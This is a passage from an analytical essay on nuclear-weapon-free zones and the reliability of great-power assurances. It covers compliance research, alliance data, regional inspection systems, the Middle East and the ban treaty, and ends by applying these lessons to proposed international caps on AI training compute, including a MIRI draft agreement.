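The power's reputation may be a stronger restraint. If it breaks one promise, other states may stop trusting the rest, and governments have sometimes gone to war partly to avoid that. But Henry's *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* disputes the common belief that abandoning one ally would inevitably damage American alliances everywhere. Allies that fear a wider war more than abandonment may even welcome the decision. Other states would be much less likely to welcome a nuclear attack on a zone member, since nearly all of them depend on the same restraint. A smaller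 breach, such as a secret visit by a nuclear-armed ship, might do the power very little harm.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple model shows how these costs and temptations interact. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real zone.

Suppose a guarantor gains *v* each year that cooperation with a zone lasts, perhaps from having fewer nuclear-armed states in the region and some diplomatic goodwill. If the guarantor secretly cheats, it gains an extra *g* each year until the members discover the cheating after *L* years. Cooperation then ends for good and the guarantor gets nothing more. The discount factor *d* measures how much the guarantor cares about the future. With *d* = 0.9, a benefit next year is worth nine-tenths of the same benefit today.

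If the guarantor keeps its promise for ever, the total value is:

*v* + *vd* + *vd*² + … = *v* / (1 − *d*)

If it cheats, it receives *v* + *g* for *L* years:

(*v* + *g*)(1 − *d*^*L*) / (1 − *d*)

Keeping the promise pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Cancelling 1 − *d* from both sides leaves *v* ≥ (*v* + *g*)(1 − *d*^*L*), which rearranges to:

*g* ≤ *v* · *d*^*L* / (1 − *d*^*L*)

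The right-hand side is the largest temptation the guarantor will resist. The table shows it for a patient guarantor, a slightly less patient one, and one that cares mostly about the present.

| Years until discovery | *d* = 0.95 | *d* = 0.9 | *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19*v* | 9*v* | 1*v* |
| 2 | 9.3*v* | 4.3*v* | 0.33*v* |
| 5 | 3.4*v* | 1.4*v* | 0.03*v* |
| 10 | 1.5*v* | 0.54*v* | 0.001*v* |

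In a quiet region, a nuclear power has almost nothing to gain by breaking its promise. If *g* is a tenth of *v*, a guarantor with *d* = 0.9 will keep its word even if a breach would go undiscovered for ten years. The promise can hold for decades without facing a serious test. In a crisis, *g* might suddenly rise to 15*v*, and the same guarantor would break the promise even if everyone found out within a year. A government that fears defeat or the loss of office may also care less about the distant future, which lowers *d*, so a smaller gain would be enough to make it break the promise.

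Slow detection lowers the limit sharply because the guarantor collects *g* every year until it is caught, and the punishment comes later. With *d* = 0.9, raising *L* from one year to five cuts the limit from 9*v* to about 1.4*v*. The United Kingdom took 21 years to confirm that its ships had carried nuclear weapons in the Falklands War. A delay that long would cut the limit to about 0.12*v*.

How quickly a breach is discovered therefore depends on what the guarantor promised. Everyone would know at once if a state used a nuclear weapon, so *L* is very small for a promise of non-use. A promise not to station weapons in a territory is far easier to break unnoticed, particularly when the guarantor refuses to confirm or deny where its weapons are.

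The model overstates the penalty a guarantor faces when it is caught cheating. In the model, the zone's members respond by ending cooperation. In practice, they would mainly do this by leaving their own treaty and perhaps seeking nuclear weapons, which most could not build and which would make them less safe. A guarantor may reasonably doubt that they would do so. If they carried on as before, the guarantor would lose nothing in the model by cheating, so any gain, however small, would be reason enough to cheat. Much of the real penalty has to come from outside the zone, from rival powers, allies or the guarantor's own voters.

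### Signing what costs little

States comply with most of the treaties they join. In the early 1990s scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes concluded that threats of punishment contributed little to this compliance. They attributed most violations to vague wording, weak administration or economic and social change, and recommended consultation and technical help.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that governments mostly comply with treaties despite little enforcement, but not that this made enforcement unimportant. They imagined a school board member who supports cuts to music budgets. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts and finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes. But those orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what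 to promise, so high compliance may mean only that they sign treaties requiring what they would have done anyway.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth of cooperation" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. To show why deeper cooperation needs stronger punishment, they model two states that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and have a discount factor of 0.95. The threat of suspending the agreement for two periods is enough to support a tariff cut of 5 per cent. But as the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits, and even the threat of ending the agreement permanently cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

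Arms control offers some support for the argument. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, signed in 1972, froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The second agreement, of 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Later agreements made real cuts, including START, which reduced strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues hesitate to count these as deep cooperation without enforcement, because the Soviet system was collapsing and its behaviour was needed for the comparison.

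The Washington Naval Treaty, which the major powers concluded after the First World War, demanded more, and states broke it more often. It allowed battle cruisers converted into aircraft carriers to displace up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers Lexington and Saratoga displaced closer to 36,000. Japan violated the treaty systematically and often in secret. The United States missed most of these violations, and domestic politics made it reluctant to respond to those it knew of or suspected. Detecting violations did little good without a response, a problem Fred Iklé later described in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?".

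The nuclear powers' record on the zones largely fits the selection argument. They have mostly ratified protocols that interfere little with their plans. France, for example, ratified in the South Pacific once it had finished testing. They have not ratified the Southeast Asian protocol, which could restrict their submarines. The fact that they have never used nuclear weapons against zone members is therefore weak evidence that the protocols restrained them, especially since they haven't used them against anyone else since 1945 either.

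A reply comes mainly from the political scientist Beth Simmons. In *Compliance with International Agreements*, Simmons (1998) described how research on compliance had revived after realist approaches to international relations had pushed it aside for decades. In 2000 she tested the effect of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions such as trade. She found that governments that had accepted this obligation were less likely to impose restrictions.

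Jana von Stein re-examined the question in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). Governments that accept Article VIII may already differ from the rest in ways researchers cannot observe, such as how determined they are to keep payments free. She corrected for this statistically and concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that a treaty can attract states inclined to comply and still constrain them afterwards. They criticised the assumptions behind von Stein's method, compared states that had accepted the obligation with similar states that had not, and still found an effect.

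Simmons and Hopkins are right that the two effects can coexist, although the exchange did not settle how large the constraining effect is. Payment restrictions are common enough to compare across many countries and years, but nuclear attacks are not. Evidence of any effect of the protocols therefore has to come from smaller decisions about testing, deployment and ship routes, such as Thatcher's order to keep nuclear-armed ships outside the Falklands' territorial waters.

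### How often allies keep their word

Promises between allies have been tested much more often than promises to zones. Researchers identify wars in which an alliance obliged a state to act and check whether it did. Their estimates of how often states kept their promises range from about a quarter to three-quarters of the time, depending on which promises and wars they count.

Two studies from around 1980 measured how often states joined their allies in war, and found rates of 27 and 23 per cent. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) objected in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* that many treaties apply only in specified circumstances, so a state can stay out of an ally's war without breaking its promise. They counted only the obligations that a war had triggered, and found that allies honoured 74.5 per cent of them between 1816 and the Second World War.

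*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) used the same approach but extended the period to 2003. It found that allies honoured 50 per cent of their commitments overall. For defence pacts the figure was 41 per cent, according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Storm's percentages and case counts imply that allies honoured 36 of 59 defence commitments (61 per cent) before 1945, but only 6 of 43 (14 per cent) afterwards.

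That last figure probably exaggerates how unreliable allies have become. Aggressors have reason to attack states whose allies look unlikely to help, so reliable alliances are tested less often. Only 19 per cent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 appear in the data, compared with 53 per cent in the earlier period. NATO's collective response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 does not count, because the attacker was not a state.

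The definition of help is also narrow, since a state counts as joining a war only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or suffers at least 100 battle deaths. By these rules, the United States honoured no alliance commitments between 1945 and 2003. Storm finds only five cases in the data that tested an American defence commitment. Two come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, both of which the United States had promised to defend. Another is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when American forces supported Taiwan without entering a war. Most American treaties promise only to "act to meet the common danger" according to constitutional processes, which need not mean fighting.

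The most recent estimate is higher again. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) use updated data and several alternative coding rules to estimate that allies honoured about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two centuries. Reliability was still lower after the Second World War, particularly in alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for that result. Two-thirds is a better general guide than 14 per cent, though neither figure gives the odds that any particular promise will be kept.

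Reliability also depends on who makes the promise. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, examined commitments between 1816 and 1944 and found that major powers and non-democracies were more likely to break theirs. She argues that such states lose less by breaking an agreement. Violations were also more likely after a state's power or policymaking process had changed. An article published by IGCC, the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, disputes the importance of democracy and attributes reliability to the strategic situation and the opportunities to renege. Both explanations give zone members reason to worry, because their guarantors are all major powers with plenty of freedom to act.

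These figures are a poor guide to promises of non-use. A defence pact requires a state to send soldiers into someone else's war, while a nuclear power keeps its promise to a zone by doing nothing. But promises to do nothing are not always easier to keep. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that states honoured neutrality agreements in 78 per cent of cases and non-aggression pacts in only 37 per cent. Staying out of a war between others is easier than holding back from attacking a state when there is a reason to attack it, and a non-use protocol is closer to a non-aggression pact. Even so, 37 per cent is too low an estimate for the zones, because the data leave out pacts that never faced a war and because using a nuclear weapon would provoke a far stronger reaction than most conventional attacks.

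### Assurances and the decision to seek nuclear weapons

An assurance could also give a state less reason to build its own bomb. Jeffrey Knopf's edited volume *Security Assurances and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2012) examines this through case studies that include Japan, Libya, Sweden and Ukraine. Assurances helped in some of these cases, but usually alongside other incentives and pressures. They matter most to a government that wants nuclear weapons because it fears an attack, and much less to one that wants them for prestige or domestic political reasons.

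The evidence is stronger for guarantees of defence than for promises of restraint. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that states protected by a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Protection also gives the guarantor leverage. Gene Gerzhoy argued in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that the United States held back West Germany's nuclear ambitions partly by threatening to withdraw its military support. A zone protocol gives a nuclear power no such leverage, because the power promises only not to attack and so has no protection to withdraw.

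The effect of a negative assurance is hard to isolate. Most non-nuclear states have received one in some form, so few are left for comparison, and states that join a zone have usually already decided against nuclear weapons. The selection argument therefore applies to the members as well as to the nuclear powers.

North Korea is one of the few states to have received specific assurances while it had an active weapons programme. In October 1994 the United States agreed to provide formal assurances against the threat or use of its nuclear weapons, in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the agreement broke down after the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. In September 2005 the United States stated that it had no intention of attacking or invading North Korea with nuclear or conventional weapons.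 North Korea tested its first nuclear device 13 months later.

Disarmament would have weakened North Korea permanently, but a later president could have quickly reversed the American promise. That could explain the failure even if the promise was sincere and North Korea understood it.

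## What a zone achieves when its guarantors are absent

No state in Southeast Asia has built or hosted a nuclear weapon since the Bangkok Treaty took effect in 1997, although none of the five nuclear powers has signed its protocol. The treaty's members have kept it going for almost thirty years, so they evidently see value in it even without the great powers' promises.

### The case for zones without promises

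Samuel and colleagues make the fullest case for the members' view in an April 2026 report for the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risks. After consulting officials from every zone, they conclude that incomplete protocols do not make a zone ineffective, because much of its value comes from what neighbours no longer have to fear from one another.

A zone treaty forbids its members to develop nuclear weapons or host another state's, whatever outside powers have signed. A weapons programme in one state may make its rivals feel they need one too, and hosting a nuclear power's weapons gives that power's enemies a reason to target the region. Mongolia ran this second risk during the Cold War, when Soviet bases on its territory made it a possible nuclear target. Mendenhall (2020) points out in *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zones and Contemporary Arms Control* that the ban on hosting goes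 beyond the NPT, which allows nuclear powers to station weapons in non-nuclear states.

The officials said that Latin American governments do not have to plan for a neighbour seeking nuclear weapons, so they can spend money and attention on other things. In Southeast Asia, officials could name only one test of the ban, around 2010, when reports suggested that Myanmar might be interested in nuclear weapons. Officials also said that the 33 Latin American and Caribbean states have gained influence because other governments find their common positions on disarmament hard to ignore.

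In *Amplifying Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Leadership*, Dean, Jaworek and Melamed (2026) also view the zones positively, calling them one of the most successful and enduring parts of the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but they warn against taking this for granted.

The main weakness in the evidence is its heavy reliance on interviews, because officials who run a zone are likely to believe that it works. A region without nuclear weapons also looks the same whether a treaty prevented them or nobody wanted them. Samuel is a former special envoy of the African Commission on Nuclear Energy (AFCONE), which runs the African zone, so he knows one of the institutions from the inside but may have some loyalty to it.

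The British government paid for the project through its Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre. The United Kingdom has not signed the Southeast Asian protocol and has attached conditions to the others, so the finding that zones can work with incomplete promises suits its government. But Samuel and colleagues criticise the nuclear powers' long delays in ratification and urge governments to re-examine reservations written for a different period. They state that the report does not represent the British government's views.

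Kane and Opatowski are less confident that a zone can work without ratification. They argue that missing ratifications can undermine a zone as a framework for regional security, especially if its members created it in response to nuclear powers' actions in their region. The South Pacific zone is the obvious example, since its members wanted France to stop testing there, which a ban among Pacific island states could not achieve.

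Much of this disagreement is about what a zone is for. A treaty among neighbours can stop them from threatening one another with nuclear weapons, but it cannot stop a missile from outside. Mendenhall reports that critics have dismissed the zones as "politically vacuous" because an area free of nuclear weapons can still be attacked with them. The criticism is fair if members expected a zone to protect them from the great powers, but the critics overlook the protection it gives members from one another.

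Mendenhall also describes treaties that keep nuclear weapons out of Antarctica, outer space and the seabed. They have caused little controversy, largely because the nuclear powers helped write them and wanted to avoid an expensive arms race in places where they had no major nuclear plans. The powers' support for regional zones, by contrast, has weakened as the zones have spread and come closer to areas of strategic interest.

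### Inspections and complaints

In every zone the IAEA does most of the checking. Each government declares its nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors then compare the declarations with plant records, take measurements, and use seals and cameras to tell whether anyone has moved material between visits. Many zone members have so little nuclear material that the IAEA exempts them from most of these procedures.

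A zone treaty can add a way for members to challenge one another. Under the African treaty, a state that suspects another of a breach must first raise the matter with that state and allow it 30 days to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining state can go to AFCONE, which gives the accused state another 45 days. AFCONE may then ask the IAEA to inspect, and can send its own representatives with the inspectors. If AFCONE finds a breach, the treaty's members meet in special session and can recommend action to the African Union, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

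Two African states could therefore take a dispute through most of the process without involving the nuclear powers, but the last stage takes it to the UN Security Council, where each of the five has a veto. The IAEA also depends on the nuclear powers. The United States has traditionally paid about a quarter of its regular budget, and the agency's board reports serious breaches of safeguards to the Security Council. Mendenhall adds that no regional zone has a mechanism for verifying what outside states do.

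### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

The most developed system of checks between neighbours is the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which the two countries created in 1991. Both had built uranium enrichment plants in secret, under military rule or its legacy. Neither belonged to the NPT, and neither had yet fully accepted the Latin American zone treaty. An inspection works as follows:

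1. The operator of a nuclear plant describes its design to the national nuclear authority and keeps accounts of all material that enters, leaves or remains there.
2. The national authority sends this information to ABACC's secretariat in Rio de Janeiro, which passes it on to the IAEA.
3. ABACC chooses inspectors from a list of specialists supplied by the two governments. It sends Argentines to inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians to inspect Argentine ones.
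4. The inspectors compare the plant's records with its declarations, count and weigh items, measure or sample the material, and check seals and cameras. IAEA inspectors often work alongside them, but each agency draws its own conclusions.
5. Laboratories in one country analyse samples taken in the other.
6. The secretariat compares the results with the declared amounts and reports any discrepancy to a commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians, which asks the government concerned to correct it.

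If Argentina or Brazil seriously breaches their nuclear inspection agreement, the other may suspend or end it, and must then notify the heads of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. Neither country has ever suspended or ended the agreement. ABACC, the joint agency that runs the inspections, cannot punish either country, but each would learn early if the other were diverting nuclear material and could respond before the other had a bomb.

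The inspectors suit the work because they come from a neighbour with similar technology and its own reasons for suspicion. But the two governments may sometimes prefer to protect each other. Neither has accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, and both have commercial secrets to keep. In 2004 Brazil argued with the IAEA over how much of its centrifuges inspectors could see, and the compromise kept part of the equipment hidden. The IAEA also inspects, however, so the two countries could not simply agree to overlook a violation.

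ABACC is strong evidence that rivals can restrain each other without a great power's promise, but weaker evidence that the zone helped them do so. This is because the presidents of Argentina and Brazil began visiting each other's formerly secret nuclear plants in the late 1980s, after both countries had returned to civilian rule, and neither country became a full member of the zone until 1994. The officials whom Samuel and colleagues consulted saw ABACC and the zone as reinforcing each other. In their experience, accepting obligations under both the zone and the NPT had made it easier for countries in the region to defend their peaceful nuclear programmes internationally.

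### A permanent secretariat and an understaffed one

OPANAL, the agency for the Latin American zone, has a conference of all members, a smaller council and a permanent secretariat in Mexico City. Any member can raise a concern at its regular meetings, or sooner if the matter is urgent. Officials told Samuel and colleagues that governments often go there first with a nuclear question, which helps keep suspicions from hardening. Being permanent also helps OPANAL keep up its campaign against the nuclear powers' declarations.

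AFCONE has a wider mandate and much less capacity. It is supposed to collect reports, review peaceful nuclear activities, handle complaints and promote nuclear science across a continent. The African treaty opened for signature in 1996, but the commission had no secretariat until 2015 and began collecting information systematically only around 2022. It is short of staff and lacks the resources to verify national reports on the ground. Those reports differ in subject and quality because the contacts who send them work in foreign ministries, regulators, science ministries and universities. Many African governments do not fully understand what the commission does.

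These shortages matter more in Africa because the protocols are also incomplete. The United States has not ratified them, and the zone's members disagree with the United Kingdom over Diego Garcia, so they need officials who can pursue both matters for years. AFCONE has no established procedure for dealing with outside states. Samuel and colleagues see some promise in informal workshops in Africa that officials from nuclear powers, including the United Kingdom, have attended. This suggestion should be treated with some care because of who paid for the report, and a workshop does not bind anyone.

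A zone can work without a permanent agency like OPANAL. The Central Asian states have none and rely on an annual meeting that each hosts in turn. They have kept the zone working because they largely agree on its purpose and accept stricter IAEA inspections than other zones require. But they have had trouble even retrieving documents they had already signed. Kazakhstan has at times favoured a small coordination unit but has not succeeded in creating one, partly because the region's governments are reluctant to fund another institution.

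### Whether the members wanted the bomb

The zones' record is weak evidence that they prevent proliferation, because their treaties tend to attract the states least likely to build nuclear weapons anyway. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li (2008) examined whether and when the 109 states eligible to join a zone ratified its treaty. They found that states were less likely to ratify if they had nuclear-related resources or reasons to seek nuclear weapons, such as involvement in military conflicts.

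Fuhrmann and Li also found that states were more likely to ratify if they expected future conflict with the nuclear powers. This counts against the claim that the protocols are of secondary importance, because it suggests that some governments join partly in the hope of protection against those powers. The Southeast Asian zone has survived without this protection, but that does not show that its members were indifferent to it.

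No study appears to have measured how much the zones themselves reduce proliferation. The nearest evidence concerns the NPT, but *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that this evidence has the selection problem too. The data don't distinguish states that never wanted nuclear weapons from states that joined the treaty under pressure or states whose new government regrets joining but is afraid to leave.

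Of the 13 statistical studies that CSIS discusses, six found that the NPT was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In the study that CSIS considers the most advanced, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for self-selection by matching NPT members with non-members that were similar in other ways, including how likely they were to ratify. They estimated that non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and members a 1.14 per cent chance. If those rates stayed constant, about half of the non-members and about 11 per cent of the members would start a programme within ten years.

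Matching cannot correct for governments' secret intentions, but according to CSIS, those intentions would have to differ quite a lot to reverse the result. Even if the NPT had this effect, it would reveal little about what a zone adds, because almost all zone members also belong to the NPT.

Judging by the histories of individual states, the zones deserve less credit than their supporters claim. Hamel-Green, an Australian disarmament scholar, wrote in 2018 that the zones had played significant roles in preventing or reversing proliferation. But the clearest reversals came before the zone obligations took effect. South Africa dismantled its weapons about five years before the African treaty opened for signature. Kazakhstan had sent the last Soviet warheads to Russia by 1995, eleven years before the Central Asian treaty. Libya signed the African treaty in 1996 but continued a secret nuclear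 programme until 2003, when the treaty was not yet in force.

In these cases a zone could at most make an earlier decision not to seek nuclear weapons harder to undo. That can still be valuable, because states that never wanted the bomb may change their minds when a new leader takes power or the region becomes more dangerous. A government that did so would have to deceive its neighbours or leave the treaty openly, and either would give them time to react. So far, few governments bound by these treaties have tried to get nuclear weapons.

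### The zone that the Middle East does not have

Most members of existing zones had no nuclear weapons to give up, whereas Israel would have to give up its unacknowledged arsenal to join a Middle Eastern zone. Iran and Egypt first proposed such a zone to the UN General Assembly in 1974, and in 1990 Egypt widened the proposal to cover chemical and biological weapons.

Israel supports a zone in the Middle East as a long-term goal but wants peace, recognition and confidence among the region's states first. It points out that Iraq, Libya and Syria, all members of the NPT, pursued nuclear programmes in secret, and it doubts that inspections would detect another. It also insists on direct regional talks because it expects to be outvoted at the United Nations.

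Egypt wants disarmament to come before peace, arguing that Israel's refusal to join the NPT is itself a main cause of insecurity. Regional arms control talks in the early 1990s collapsed because Egypt insisted on discussing Israel's nuclear weapons, while Israel wanted to begin with confidence-building measures. Egypt itself has not joined the ban on chemical weapons and has signed but not ratified the African nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, partly to keep pressure on Israel.

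Iran still supports the zone it first proposed and calls Israel the only obstacle. Its critics reply that the IAEA has found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The Israeli and American attacks of 2025 and 2026 have given Iran more reason to demand that Israel disarm and to doubt that being in the NPT will protect it.

The United States co-sponsored a resolution in favour of the proposed Middle East zone in 1995, which helped persuade Arab states to accept the indefinite extension of the NPT. It maintains that all states in the region must agree to the zone and that outsiders cannot impose it on Israel. In November 2012 it announced that a conference on the zone planned for that year would not take place. The General Assembly later called for an annual conference, which first met in 2019. Arab states and Iran took part, but Israel and the United States stayed away.

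In an EU-funded study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Kane and Opatowski examined what outside powers would have to contribute if the region ever agreed on a treaty. As in the existing zones, these powers would commit not to use nuclear weapons against members, not to help anyone violate the treaty, and to apply its ban in any territories they control within the zone. Negotiators would also have to settle how the treaty affected foreign military bases and whether nuclear-capable ships needed permission or had to give notice before entering territorial waters.

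Since this zone would also cover chemical and biological weapons, the negotiators would need to consider how that affects the outside powers' assurances. Officials in the region have yet to discuss most of these matters in detail. Kane and Opatowski, who regard the protocols as an important incentive for states to join, recommend that the negotiators keep the nuclear powers informed while drafting, invite comments and discuss possible reservations before finishing the text.

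However, the promises on offer do not match what the main parties fear. Israel worries about Iran and other states in the region, and would probably want a guarantee of help if one of them cheated. It does not need an American promise not to attack it with nuclear weapons. Such a promise would mean more to Iran, but both of its recent attackers used conventional weapons, which the promise would not cover.

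The long failure to create a zone in the Middle East also limits how far the optimistic argument about neighbours applies. Samuel and colleagues show how a zone can work once its members have agreed to exclude nuclear weapons, but states in the Middle East have not agreed. The great powers could make an agreement more attractive, and stronger American pressure might persuade Israel to negotiate. Yet all five powers have endorsed the aim for decades without producing a treaty.

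### The nuclear ban treaty

No nuclear-armed state has taken part in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which was adopted at the United Nations in July 2017 and entered into force in January 2021. It forbids its parties to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, or to host another state's. Most of the parties already belong to a nuclear-weapon-free zone, so the treaty changes little about their own weapons policy.

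Its supporters want to stigmatise nuclear weapons now while building institutions that could help states disarm later, according to Herzog (2026) in *Dual-Track Nuclear Disarmament*. Nuclear-armed states don't need to join at the start, but the strategy will succeed only if some of them eventually change their minds.

The ban treaty has no protocols in which the nuclear powers promise not to attack its parties. *Treaty Law to Signal to Outsiders* argues that it could still provide a basis for such promises, because its parties, much like zone members, show outsiders that they want nothing to do with nuclear weapons. This is plausible as a legal design, but the powers show no interest in it. France, the United Kingdom and the United States declared on the day the treaty was adopted that they did not intend to join. Samuel and colleagues note that the nuclear powers have recognised the zones,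 however incompletely, but refuse to accept the ban treaty as a framework for their own conduct. A state like Mongolia, which fits no regional zone, can join like-minded states in the ban treaty, but membership does not give it the assurance it wants from the nuclear powers.

The treaty's first review conference met in New York for a week from 30 November 2026, with South Africa presiding. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, rejected the idea that international tension justified delaying disarmament, Africanews reported. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The treaty had 75 parties by then, and 26 signatories that had not ratified it attended, along with 46 observers.

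Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had influenced the nuclear powers anyway. She pointed out that the United Kingdom had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France had expanded its compensation law for test victims during the meeting. The timing suggests the conference may have had some influence, but campaigners in both countries had pressed for such measures for years, and neither step affects the nuclear weapons the two countries hold today.

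The parties to the ban treaty agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help from governments and other organisations. They postponed a decision on an international trust fund for helping victims and cleaning up contaminated land. Under the treaty, a party that has tested nuclear weapons is responsible for helping the states it affected, but the countries that carried out the tests have not joined, so for now the money has to come from voluntary donors.

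## What an AI zone would be and whose consent it would need

No AI zone appears to be in force. By early December 2026 the United States and China, the two leading AI states, had agreed to hold talks, warn each other of serious incidents and keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither had accepted a treaty limit on the AI systems it may build. Such limits exist only in proposals, and some of these borrow openly from nuclear arms control.

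Developers train an AI model by using specialised chips to process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal values until it performs well. Compute is the processing power this takes, and researchers measure a training run's total in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. More compute has generally produced more capable models, so a limit on FLOP is a rough way to limit what AI can do. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

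An AI zone would cap compute or capabilities by international agreement and could take three forms. The states of a region could renounce frontier AI and ask the leading AI states for assurances, much as members of nuclear-weapon-free zones do with the nuclear powers. A coalition that includes the leading AI states could cap training among its members and deny chips to everyone else. Or states could ban a single use of AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

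### A region that renounces frontier AI

Members of a regional AI zone would agree not to train frontier models and not to let anyone else train them on their territory. Following the nuclear protocols, they might then ask the United States and China not to help a member break its ban, not to train forbidden models in data centres inside the zone, and not to use AI to attack members, for example by breaking into their computer networks. The promise not to attack would be much harder to monitor than its nuclear counterpart. Everyone would notice a nuclear explosion, but the victim of a cyberattack may not know for months who carried it out or whether the attacker used AI.

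The ban itself would need only the members' consent. A region with no frontier developers would give up little by joining, just as most members of the nuclear zones gave up no weapons programme. Data centres complicate this, because several regions host or want to host them, and the most advanced chips in them are mostly American.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in third countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. The first four belong to the Southeast Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone and Brazil to the Latin American one. The United States did not need these countries' agreement.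 It already has much influence over how much advanced computing they can have, and can tighten or relax its rules for reasons unrelated to what they want.

The exemption could cause trouble for a regional AI zone. An American company might be able to build a data centre in Malaysia with chips that a Malaysian company would need a licence to import. If Malaysia had banned frontier training, it would have to enforce the ban against a foreign company whose government might not support the ban. Mauritius would face a similar difficulty with the base on Diego Garcia, but Malaysia would be in a stronger position because its sovereignty over the site is undisputed and it could cut off the electricity.

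### The agreement drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, has published a much more detailed text for a coalition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting progress towards AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. The institute is known for arguing that such AI would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods.

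The draft sets these limits:

- It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- It prohibits post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. This includes any further training of models that predate the agreement.
- It requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which may use only methods on an approved list.
- It leaves training runs below 10^22 FLOP unregulated.
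- It allows groups of chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and neither was at the very frontier in 2025. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, because developers could otherwise get more capable models from the same compute. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that would need more study.

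People could keep using existing models, so they would give up less under the agreement. But this also creates an inequality that the text does not state explicitly. American and Chinese companies would keep the models they had already trained, while a country that started later could not legally train similar ones. The NPT likewise let five states keep their nuclear weapons, though it at least committed them to negotiate on disarmament.

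Any state could join the coalition, but an Executive Council consisting initially of the United States and China would run it. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget, appoint the Director-General and approve challenge inspections, which are inspections of suspicious sites at another party's request. It could make these decisions only by consensus, and each member could also veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. On this wording, either country could apparently block a challenge inspection of its own data centres. Scher and colleagues give special weight to the two countries' independent means of checking on each other. Those means would make a veto less damaging to the United States and China, but states such as Chile or Kenya would have nothing comparable.

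The Council would be small so that fewer governments have to agree when the rules need changing. Scher and colleagues also argue that the arrangement reflects where power over AI lies. They leave room for other states with significant power over AI development to join later.

The draft corrects one weakness of the nuclear zones, because the United States and China would accept the same cap as everyone else. A smaller member would still depend on those two countries to obey the cap and to enforce it.

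States that stayed out would be much worse off than states outside a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Only parties could own or operate chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The coalition would control exports of chips and manufacturing equipment, and could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, take stronger measures to disrupt a forbidden project. Parties would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop development in non-party states.

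Scher and colleagues' draft agreement aims to cover the whole world rather than one region. The NPT has survived four additional states acquiring nuclear weapons, but they argue that their agreement could not survive even one failure, because a single superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal. They roughly estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

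They also explain why it departs from the UN's guidelines for nuclear-weapon-free zones, under which the states of a region should agree to the arrangement freely. A government that joined the coalition to keep its supply of chips would have legally consented, but with little choice. The draft also offers incentives, such as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

### Miotti's compute cap of 2023

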